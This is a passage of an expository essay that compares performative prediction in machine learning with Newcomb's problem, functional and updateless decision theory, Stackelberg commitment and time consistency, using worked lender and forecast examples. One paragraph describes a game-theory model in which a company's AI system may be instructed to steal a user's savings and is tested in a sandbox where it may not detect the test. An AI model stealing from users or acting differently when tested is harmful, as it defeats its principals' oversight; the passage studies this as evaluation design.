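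Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to cases in which the other party only resembles the agent, as long as the other's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. In their main example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first decision and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion rises from 1/6 to 5/6 as Dorothea's rises from 0 to 1. Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's decisions as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea then gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable: cooperating never, about 36% of the time, or about 88% of the time. As in the coordination game, the ratifiable policies include both the best policy (88%) and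 the worst (36%).

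## Where does the parallel with decision theory break down?

The notation that V(p, p′) and L(θ, φ) share omits when the world responds and how the responder learned what to respond to. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on these two details, and deployed models differ from Newcomb's problem in both.

### A deployed model causes the change in its data

Newcomb's predictor fills the box, or leaves it empty, before the agent chooses, whereas a lender's applicants change their behaviour after the lender deploys a model, and because of it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes this causal effect explicit by writing the performative risk of θ as the expected loss given do(Θ = θ), where "do" means that someone sets the model to θ.

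A lender that follows causal decision theory and has not yet deployed anything ranks each model by its loss on the data that deploying it would produce, so it picks the optimal model. In the example where applicants shift their features by the deployed weight, it picks a weight of 0.835 rather than the stable weight of 1. Yet the same theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and two-boxing corresponds to the stable model.

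A stable model is where a learner settles when it ignores its own influence on the outcome, so a causal reasoner would generally not choose it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such a learner with a stop-gradient, an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as constant when calculating a slope. Applying it to the outcome probabilities removes the steering slope and keeps only the learning slope. A causal reasoner who knew that her forecast affected the outcome would have no reason to remove the steering slope.

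Causal reasoning does favour best-responding once the world has finished reacting. Suppose applicants take a month to adapt to a new weight, and the lender has been using 1, with a loss of 2. If it switches to 0.835, its loss rises to 2.05 for a month, because applicants are still shifting by 1, and then stays at 1.84. A lender that plans to stay in business should therefore switch. A lender in its last month at 0.835 should instead raise its weight, because applicants won't have time to react, just as the contents of Newcomb's box won't change after the choice. Applicants have already shifted by 0.835, and the best weight for their data is 1.18, with a loss of 1.64.

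A lender can also face the timing of Newcomb's problem from the start, like the forecaster with the sealed envelope. This happens if applicants must arrange their finances before the lender publishes its model, and correctly predict which model it will publish. A lender that reasons causally then ends up at the stable weight of 1, while one that reasons evidentially chooses 0.835. L(θ, φ) is the same function as before, but θ is now the model that applicants expect, and publishing a different one would not change what they did.

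### Causal or evidential, act or policy

Evidential decision theory and policy-level evaluation both recommend one-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem, but their recommendations differ when the agent can see into both boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses this second version as one of three examples of cases where, on the usual view, people would be better off if they were irrational.

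To work this out with the payoffs of 10 and 5, we need an exact rule for the predictor. Suppose he fills the right-hand box if he expects the agent to take only that box when she sees it full, and his predictions are right nine times out of ten. A policy must then specify what she does if she sees the box full and what she does if she sees it empty.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
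|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 9.5 |
| Take one | Take one | 9 |
| Take both | Take both | 6 |
| Take both | Take one | 1.5 |

The best policy is to take only the right-hand box when it is full. But an agent who sees that it is full gets 15 from taking both boxes and 10 from taking only that one. A causal reasoner takes both, and so does an evidential reasoner, because she can already see what is in the box and her act tells her nothing more about it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidential reasoners. Many of them were thinking about what it would have been good to commit to, and accepted that their argument also supported taking one box when both were transparent.

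Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from Brian Skyrms. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Standard evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while causal decision theory recommends smoking, because refraining would not affect the lesion.

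Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal reasoner two binding commitments. One, taking effect before the prediction, would make her take a single box. The other, taking effect before the cancer spreads, would stop her from smoking. She would accept the first because it makes a full box more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. She can therefore judge policies while still reasoning causally.

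| Way of choosing | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, one seen full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, act by act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential, act by act | One box | Both boxes | Refrain |
| Causal, whole policy in advance | One box | One box | Smoke |
| Evidential, whole policy in advance | One box | One box | Refrain |

A modeller who looks for the optimal model belongs in the third row. Suppose a lender has used low weights only in boom years, when few borrowers defaulted. Its records will show low losses alongside low weights, even if the weights had no effect on the losses. A modeller who chose a low weight because of this correlation would make the mistake that causal reasoners see in refusing to smoke. The distribution map rules out this mistake because D(θ) is defined as the effect of deploying θ.

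### Predictors that run a copy

A causal reasoner can also one-box without any commitment if she thinks the predictor may be simulating her. With payoffs of 10 and 5, one-boxing gains her 10 if she is the simulated copy and loses her 5 if she is the real agent, so it has the higher expected payoff if her probability of being the copy is above one third.

This argument depends on how the predictor works. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives several methods of prediction that don't involve copying the agent. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor might only ask where the agent is from. Or he might paint the transparent box her favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. The puzzle arises as long as he predicts better than chance, and in these cases the agent has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation.

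Most deployed models are in the same position. Applicants read a lender's rule, or hear about it from friends, and borrow accordingly. None of them simulates the lender's deliberations, so the lender can't arrive at the optimal model by considering whether it might be an applicant's simulation. The lender has a more direct reason to choose that model, because its choice changes what applicants do.

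AI systems are an exception because other people can run copies of them. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it has instructions to steal, Bobble ends up with $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and declines. Bobble then shares enough of the source code for her to test the system in a sandbox, where it either cannot tell that it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge.

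If someone paid Alice more than a test cost her, she would always test. Bobble would then be a Stackelberg leader and would instruct its system to cooperate. If a test costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which Alice tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, while Bobble orders a theft 7% of the time. Bobble can see the value of cooperating without a theory about copies, because it writes the instructions before Alice runs the test and they cause the result.

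### Responding to acts or to policies

The predictor in Bell and colleagues' version knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of a random draw. Other predictors might foresee the draw too. In Death in Damascus, tossing a fair coin saves the agent half the time because Death knows only the odds. If he could foresee the toss, he would be waiting for her every time and she would get nothing.

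When a predictor foresees the act itself, a policy that takes the first act with probability p is worth

pV(1, 1) + (1 − p)V(0, 0).

This is a straight line in p, so randomising never beats the better of the two pure policies. But V(p, p) can be curved, with its highest point between 0 and 1, as in Death in Damascus. The row player in the first section also lost the benefit of randomising when she let the column player see the result of her toss.

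Nozick's original predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to randomise at all. An agent who one-boxes half the time then gets 2.5 on average, all from the transparent box, whereas she would get 7.5 on average with the predictor in Bell and colleagues' version.

People may respond to the model that is drawn or only to the odds of each model being drawn. Depositors react to the forecast that the newspaper prints, so a newspaper that drew its forecast at random could do no better on average than one that always printed the best single forecast. A lender might gain by randomising its threshold if applicants have to prepare before the draw, because they can then react only to the odds. A distribution map defined only for single models does not specify which of these cases applies to a mixture of models.

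### If one-boxers are richer, are they right?

The best-known argument for one-boxing appeals to the results. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. People who one-box end up richer than people who two-box.
2. They end up richer because of how they choose.
3. The rational way to choose is the way that leaves the chooser richest.

It follows that one-boxing is the rational choice, even for someone standing in front of the boxes.

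The first premise is true if one averages over all one-boxers and all two-boxers. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. But Schwarz points out that the result depends on which agents one compares. Two-boxers do better among agents whose opaque box is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) and among those whose box is empty ($1,000 against nothing). *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly objects that the claim to get "the most utility" is sometimes about acts and sometimes about agents or the rules they follow.

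Counting payoffs over a whole lifetime means including other problems the agent might meet. Schwarz describes one called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but those who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, which resembles the original problem, and seldom meet anything like the revenge. That seems right, but it makes the first premise a claim about which situations are common.

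Two-boxers usually attack the second premise. They say the one-boxer is richer because the predictor offered her more. She could have had $1,001,000 and took $1,000,000, while the two-boxer could have had at most $1,000 and took all of it. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, the predictor rewards irrationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair in this way. They imagine a predictor who pays people for choosing the alphabetically first option because their decision rule tells them to, which wouldn't convince anyone that the rule is good. But Newcomb's predictor cares only about what the agent will do, not how she decides, so anyone can earn the million by predictably taking one box. This is a good answer to the charge that the game is rigged against a particular theory, but it doesn't answer the two-boxer's other point, that the offer is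 already in front of the agent when she chooses.

Commitment matters most in the third premise. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who knows about the problem before the prediction should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Such an agent will one-box, and it was rational for her to arrange that, but in his view she makes no decision when the time comes. An agent who never bound herself still has a choice, and the benefits of binding give her no reason to act as though she were bound.

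The duopoly supports this distinction. The leader earned its profit of 18 because it couldn't revise its output, and a firm that is free to revise can't earn the same profit just by noticing how well committed firms do. The argument from riches therefore shows that one-boxing is the best commitment. It shows that one-boxing is the best choice for an unbound agent only if we accept the third premise, which two-boxers deny.

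Schwarz also doubts that an engineer who wanted a successful agent would need to change its decision theory, since she could change what it cares about instead. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma against a clone, two prisoners who stay silent get one year each, and two who confess get five each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who minds her clone's years as much as her own would try to minimize their total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so she can choose it by ordinary causal reasoning. Schwarz concedes that caring about others wouldn't make an agent one-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never comes up.

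### Three theories that need no binding

Several theories reject the gap between the best commitment and the best choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output would have the best results, wherever the function is computed. Two working calculators that add the same numbers give the same answer, although neither affects the other. Likewise, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent reaches the conclusion that she will reach, so she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. She also smokes in the lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such an agent doesn't need binding commitments.

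In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent ranks complete policies by their expected payoff under the beliefs she held before observing anything, then carries out the part of the best policy that applies to what she sees. In the table for transparent boxes, she picks the policy worth 9.5 and leaves the 5 behind even when she sees that the box is full. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from 2010, an agent should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, whether or not she ever had the chance.

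All three recommend what a leader would commit to, but each needs an account of what depends on the decision. Functional decision theory has the hardest task. An agent who two-boxes has to consider what would follow if a mathematical function had an output other than its actual one, which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz objects that there are no good models of such suppositions. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the function had given the other answer would imply that the box contains a million, but also that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an open problem.

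*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and no sign wherever the familiar one shows a minus. The two calculators do the same sum in different notation if the foreign sign means "positive", but different sums if it means "negative", and nothing inside the machines determines which it means.

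A modeller doesn't face this difficulty, because what would happen under another model is an ordinary causal question. She can answer it by deploying that model and collecting data, though this may be expensive. The map D(θ) gives the data distribution that results from deploying each model θ, and functional decision theory still lacks an equivalent.

### The visible bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* tests the theory on a case in which the agent can see the harm her policy will do her. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and her note says that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe,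 so no one will ever learn what she does or respond to it.

Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should pay the $100. Under functional decision theory, she should take Left, because an agent with that policy would almost certainly have found Left empty and paid nothing. The critique calls this recommendation absurd because it violates a rule that any theory should follow, that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one she prefers.

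The recommendation comes from comparing the expected costs of the two policies. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. Under a policy of taking Left, the agent dies with a probability of one in 10²⁴. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of that risk is a tiny fraction of a cent, and Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. Defenders of the updateless view accept this conclusion and compare the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. The analogy is imperfect because the gambler can't take back the stake, while this agent can still avoid the bomb by taking Right.

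The case also doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation saw. Suppose it saw the same bomb and the same note, so the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and suppose she reasons causally and cares only about what happens to the real person. If her policy is to take Right, she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Switching to Left would save the real person $100 if she is the simulation but kill her if she is real, so she keeps to Right. If her policy is to take Left, the real person almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Switching to Right would then place a bomb in front of a real person who is going to take Left, so she keeps to Left. Both policies are ratifiable, as in the coordination game, and the argument from copies gives no reason to prefer either. If she instead cares only about her own survival, whether she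 is real or simulated, she takes Right.

Schwarz makes the same criticism with smaller stakes. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He calls the recommendation insane, but admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other would accept.

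Another of his cases doesn't depend on that clash of intuitions. A man is sure that having children would make his life miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none and he would not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under the theory he should have children, and he leads a worse life than a causal reasoner would. This happens because the theory evaluates his choice by what would happen if everyone who follows the theory chose differently, including people who chose before he was born. A lender looking for its optimal model considers only what would happen if its own model were different.

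### When does the agent choose?

Some economists and philosophers regard Newcomb's problem as a question of time consistency. A plan is time-consistent if the planner will still want to carry it out when the time comes. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the prediction is to one-box, but the best act afterwards is to two-box. These answers conflict only if someone treats them as answers to the same question. Governments face a similar problem when they announce a policy and later want to depart from it. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, reports that Robert Sugden compared the problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a person is paid a large reward for intending to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin later, but has no reason to drink it once she has the money.

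This reading explains why both camps find their answer obvious. It doesn't settle what someone should do if she first hears of the problem after the prediction is made, as in Nozick's version. Two-boxers say that she has missed her chance to commit. Followers of the three theories above say that she can still act as if she had committed.

Weber changes the game so that the agent is unsure who moves first. A being puts 10 or nothing in the opaque box. The agent chooses without seeing it. Then, with probability w, the being observes her choice and can change the contents, and he wants them to match what she did. Let x be the amount he put in at the start. Her expected payoffs are

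- (1 − w)x + 10w for one-boxing
- (1 − w)x + 5 for two-boxing.

The amount x does not affect the comparison, and one-boxing is at least as good whenever w is ½ or more. The being knows w, so he can predict what the agent will do and fill the box correctly at the start. His predictions are always right in equilibrium, whether she takes one box or two. With the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000, the agent one-boxes if she thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that he can still change the contents.

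A two-boxer can accept all of Weber's proposed resolution of the paradox. In the original story the predictor has already acted, so w is zero and Weber's agent takes both boxes. When w is positive, one-boxing can cause the box to be full, and causal decision theory already takes that into account. The game is more useful as a scale between the Nash and Stackelberg solutions. At w = 0 the agent best-responds to contents that are already fixed, while at w = 1 the predictor reacts to whatever she does, which makes her the leader.

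The lender can be placed on the same scale. Suppose a share w of applicants wait to see the weight it deploys, and the rest prepare in advance for the weight they expect. If the lender deploys φ when applicants expect θ, its loss is

(2 − φ)² + φ²[(1 − w)θ² + wφ²].

Setting the slope with respect to φ to zero, and requiring that applicants expect the right weight, gives

θ + (1 + w)θ³ = 2.

| Share who wait to see the weight | Weight | Loss |
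|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (stable) | 2.00 |
| ½ | 0.90 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 0.835 (optimal) | 1.84 |

Weber's agent switches abruptly from two boxes to one at w = ½ because her payoffs are linear. The lender's weight moves gradually from the stable value to the optimal one, and the lender gets about 85% of the possible improvement when only half of its applicants wait to see what it does.

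## Who leads, and what makes a commitment hold?

A modeller who deploys an optimal model that isn't stable soon has data on which another model does better. In the biased coin example, the optimal model, θ = 0.4, has a loss of 0.17, and refitting to the data it produces gives θ = 0.3. Switching to θ = 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.16, but only until the coin reacts to the new forecast.

| Model in use | Loss once the coin has reacted | Best refit | Loss of the refit before the coin reacts |
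|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (optimal) | 0.1700 | 0.3 | 0.1600 |
| 0.3 | 0.1750 | 0.275 | 0.1744 |
| 0.275 | 0.1778 | 0.269 | 0.1778 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 0.1789 | 0.267 | 0.1789 |

Each refit closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Each also does better than the previous model on the data at hand, but the modeller still ends up worse off than when she started.

A patient modeller can resist, provided the coin reacts only to the last forecast she published. Suppose she minimises her total loss over many periods and gives each period's loss δ times the weight of the one before. Her model affects this period's fit through the learning slope, and next period's data through the steering slope. She settles where the learning slope plus δ times the steering slope is zero, which for the coin is

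θ = μ/(1 − ε − δε).

She settles on the stable model at δ = 0 and the optimal one at δ = 1. At δ = 0.9 she settles on 0.381, most of the way to the optimum, without making any commitment.

### When people look ahead

Patience stops working when people react to what they expect the modeller to do next. Governments face the same problem, known as time consistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic treatment. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never pay for dams and levees there, they wouldn't build. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice is to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

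Their main example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate when inflation turns out higher than people expected, and rises above it when inflation turns out lower. Kydland and Prescott leave the government's objective general, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let the natural rate be 5%, let θ be the inflation rate that people expect, and let φ be the rate the government chooses. Unemployment is then 5 + θ − φ. If the government dislikes both evils equally, its loss is

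L(θ, φ) = (5 + θ − φ)² + φ².

A government that could commit would choose zero inflation, with unemployment at 5% and a loss of 25. But once people expect zero, its best choice is 2.5% inflation, which cuts unemployment to 2.5% and the loss to 12.5. People foresee this and expect more than zero. The only rate the government will choose when people expect it is 5%. Unemployment is then still 5%, but the loss is 50, twice what it would be with commitment.

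If people simply expected last year's inflation to continue, a patient government could hold out, like the modeller with the coin. Kydland and Prescott accept that standard planning methods would suit such a public, but they think people know too much about how governments choose for that assumption to be plausible. A government can't change this year's expectations by caring more about next year, because people formed them before it acted. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes future policymakers count the effect of their choices on what people decide today, rather than to short-sightedness.

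They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will be made the same way. A consistent policy is optimal only if later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if changes in those decisions don't affect the objective. Either condition makes the steering slope zero.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a process very close to retraining. In their model economy, econometricians estimate how firms invest, a policymaker picks the best rule for an investment tax credit assuming firms' behaviour won't change, firms adapt to the rule, and the econometricians estimate again. In most of their examples this process settled on a consistent rule, but in each of those they could find another rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. In one case the economy improved for two rounds, got worse after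 the third, and ended up worse than if the tax credit had never varied. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round.

They proposed taking the choice away from the policymaker. They wanted simple rules, so that anyone could see a departure, and suggested that Congress might legislate changes that take effect only after two years. A delay would also help with the coin. If a refit took effect only after the coin had adjusted to it, the modeller would never get the loss of 0.16. She would leave the model alone, because keeping it would give a loss of 0.17 and refitting it would give 0.175.

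### What has to be fixed

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying the two conditions for a useful commitment: the leader can't reverse it, and the other side reliably learns of it. Game theorists usually take both for granted. Conitzer remarks that most game theorists would see the Stackelberg version of a game as a different game, with its own order of moves, rather than a different way of solving the same one. He also cites Schelling's complaint that once a theorist has written the commitment into the game as a move, the interesting part of the problem is gone.

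The leader doesn't always have to fix her choice completely. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) assumes only that she can rule out some of her actions. Suppose the modeller with the coin can't commit to a particular model but can credibly promise never to go below 0.4. Given the data that 0.4 produces, the loss rises steadily above 0.3, so 0.4 is the best model she has left and she keeps it. A promise never to go above 0.4 wouldn't help, because she is tempted to go lower. The paper likewise concludes that the form of a commitment matters more than how much commitment there is. For one class of simple commitments, the leader's payoff always lies between her payoffs in simultaneous play and under full Stackelberg commitment, but this isn't true in general.

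### What if the other side can't see clearly?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower has even a slight chance of misreading her choice. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs for Bagwell's example. S is the action each player takes in the Stackelberg outcome, C is the action each takes in the outcome of simultaneous play, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

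| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C always earns the leader one more than S, so when the two move simultaneously, both play C and she gets 4. If the follower sees her choice before he moves, she plays S, he answers with S, and she gets 5.

Now suppose he sees a signal that is right 99% of the time. If he is certain that the leader plays S, he will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then she can switch to C without changing his response and collect 6, so he can't be certain that she plays S. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one where both play C and he ignores the signal. The same argument holds at 99.99% accuracy, because the follower works out the leader's choice instead of observing it.

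van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In another equilibrium of the same game, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to be a true report of a rare C as a false report of a common S, so the follower is indifferent when he sees one. He answers it with S about 49% of the time, which is just enough punishment to make the leader indifferent too. She earns 4.99, almost the full value of leading. By playing C occasionally she gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal.

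Turocy calculated that a signal accuracy of 75% is enough for an equilibrium of this kind to exist. At that accuracy the leader earns 4.5, which preserves half of her original advantage. There is also an equilibrium in which she plays S only rarely, so the existence of these equilibria doesn't determine whether she keeps her lead. In Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria, they choose the one close to Stackelberg.

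Huck and Müller tested the question on economics students in Berlin. In each of three versions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played a similar game for five rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. The table gives the number of leaders who chose S.

| Round | Perfect signal | 99% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
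| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

The last two columns rise, whereas they would fall towards zero if people played Bagwell's equilibrium. Huck and Müller conclude that, with experience, play in both noisy versions comes close to the Stackelberg outcome. (They suspect that the leaders with a perfect signal drifted away from S out of boredom.) The evidence is consistent but modest, because the groups were small and each player had only two choices. Noise mattered at first, since only 7 of the 20 leaders with the least reliable signal began with S.

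Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that noise in the duopoly again removes every pure equilibrium except simultaneous play. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) finds that the leader's advantage returns if the range of the noise is small enough. With more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, except for certain special payoffs, a little noise approximately preserves at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation.

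A small fee for observing the leader's choice can undermine commitment as much as noise can. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the follower can pay to see the choice exactly, but in many standard games the payoffs are the same as if he couldn't see it at all. If he is sure what he would find, he won't pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to keep her word. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, presumably because the follower then has something to learn by checking.

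A distribution map leaves all of this out, because it makes the data depend only on the deployed model. If a lender keeps its formula secret and applicants reason about what it must be using, the lender faces the same temptation that removes the leader's advantage in Bagwell's game. But few applicants reason this way, because most don't know the lender's losses and can only go by whom it has approved recently.

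### Learning a commitment from a record

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study followers in that position. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the follower, who doesn't know the leader's payoffs, sees only N actions drawn from it. He uses the observed frequencies as his estimate of the strategy and best-responds to them. Security researchers similarly assume that an attacker can watch the guards for weeks before he strikes. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that without such observation, Nash equilibrium would arguably be the more natural solution.

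The row player's game from the first section shows how a short record affects a mixed commitment. She does best by playing Bottom half the time, which earns her 3.5 if the column player knows the odds and breaks the tie in her favour. If he estimates them from an odd number of past plays, half the time he will see more Tops than Bottoms and choose Left. In general, if she plays Bottom with probability p and he wrongly chooses Left with probability w, she earns 4 − p − 2w.

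| Probability of Bottom | Odds known exactly | 25 plays observed | 101 plays observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 3.09 | 3.36 |
| 0.7 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The commitment that is optimal in theory does worse than playing Bottom every time, and giving the column player more observations doesn't help. A safety margin of 0.001 is enough when the column player knows the exact probabilities, but the row player needs a margin of about 0.2 when the column player has to estimate them from 25 observations.

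Muthukumar and Sahai prove that, outside zero-sum games, an optimal mixed commitment usually lies exactly where the follower would switch to another reply, so even a tiny error in his estimate of her strategy can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. They construct safer commitments by moving slightly inside the region where he gives the reply she wants, with a smaller margin the more of her play he has observed. Her payoff then approaches the Stackelberg payoff as his observations accumulate. They also find that she can gain very little by misleading him. In a zero-sum game, his mistakes can only help her, so it may even be to her advantage if he has few observations.

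This assumes that the follower believes the record reflects a fixed strategy. An older literature on reputation, which Muthukumar and Sahai review, explains why a leader might keep to one strategy without being bound to it. It began with a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting each one costs more than sharing the market, yet real firms often fight. If competitors think there is some chance that the store always fights, then even a store that doesn't can gain by acting as if it does, because if it gives in once, every later competitor will know that it doesn't always fight. When there are enough competitors still to come, the store behaves almost as if it had committed to fighting. Similarly, a lender with a long public record of leaving its formula unchanged could keep applicants expecting the same formula, for as long as the lender expects many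 more applicants.

### The slower side leads

A lender that retrains its model every night will struggle to convince anyone that it will keep the model fixed. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) make the order of moves depend on how often each side updates. They call a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it scores, and reactive if it updates faster.

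The side that changes more slowly leads, because the other side has time to best-respond to its choice. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can find the emails that get past it, so the filter's designer leads and should choose a filter that works well after they have adapted. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. A spammer then gains little from beating the present filter and should choose the emails that will do best after the filter has adjusted to them.

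Zrnic and colleagues prove versions of this for players who learn from experience. They assume that, over the long run, people do about as well on average as they would have with the best fixed choice. If the decision-maker is proactive, and its loss after people adapt is convex, it can approach the optimal model by trying small variations and waiting for people to respond to each. If it is reactive, ordinary retraining lets it track people's behaviour, and the outcome approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which people lead. An online platform can usually update at any speed, so it can choose whether to lead or follow.

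The decision-maker may prefer to follow. In one published example, it predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight, and people can raise the feature by up to B to get a higher prediction. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome equals the true feature plus noise, and B is 2. If the decision-maker leads, everyone raises the feature by 2 for any positive weight. The best weight is then 0.2, and people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the people lead, they know the decision-maker will respond to a shift of s with a weight of 1/(1 + s²). They gain s/(1 + s²), which is largest at s = 1, where the weight is 0.5 and the gain is 0.5. The decision-maker's loss, measured as half the mean squared error and excluding the noise, falls from 0.4 to 0.25. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

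The same thing happens with the lender whose stable weight was 1 and optimal weight was 0.835. If applicants shift by s and the lender uses weight φ, the lender's loss is (2 − φ)² + s²φ² and the applicants' average payoff is sφ − s²/2.

| Who leads | Weight | Shift | Lender's loss | Applicants' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | 0.835 | 0.835 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
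| The applicants | 1.44 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

Both sides do best when the applicants lead. The applicants shift less because they know that the more they shift, the less weight the lender will give the feature, and this makes the feature more informative for the lender. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and colleagues prove that when only people with a negative label can shift, neither side is worse off if the people lead. In their simulations, both sides often did strictly better, though the difference disappeared when people could shift only a little.

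These results rest on the strong assumption that the applicants act as a single player. When everyone else shifts by 0.63 and the weight is 1.44, an applicant acting alone would do best to shift by 1.44, which raises her payoff from 0.70 to 1.03, because her own shift is too small to change the weight. If every applicant reasons this way, none of them holds back, and the only outcome that neither side wants to change is the stable one, with a weight of 1. To lead, applicants would have to bind themselves to one another. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing in which drivers went offline together to make the platform raise its prices, and then came back. Without that kind of coordination, a lender that retrains quickly gives up its lead without the applicants gaining it.

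### Several modellers, one population

Banks that compete for the same borrowers have to consider each other as well as the borrowers. Zhang and colleagues point out that if one bank tightens its threshold, more applicants turn to the others. In the Nash equilibrium of Narang and colleagues, each bank acts as leader toward the borrowers and best-responds to its rivals. In their performatively stable equilibrium, each bank takes both its rivals' choices and its data as given.

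To see how far apart these are, suppose n newspapers publish forecasts of the same coin, and the coin reacts to their average. Each paper's forecast then moves the probability by ε/n times its model. In a performatively stable equilibrium each paper's learning slope is zero, so all of them publish μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267, just as one paper would. In the Nash equilibrium each paper also counts its own share of the steering slope, and they all publish

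θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/n).

| Newspapers | Model in the Nash equilibrium | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.1700 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.1732 |
| 10 | 0.276 | 0.1777 |
| Very many | 0.267 | 0.1789 |

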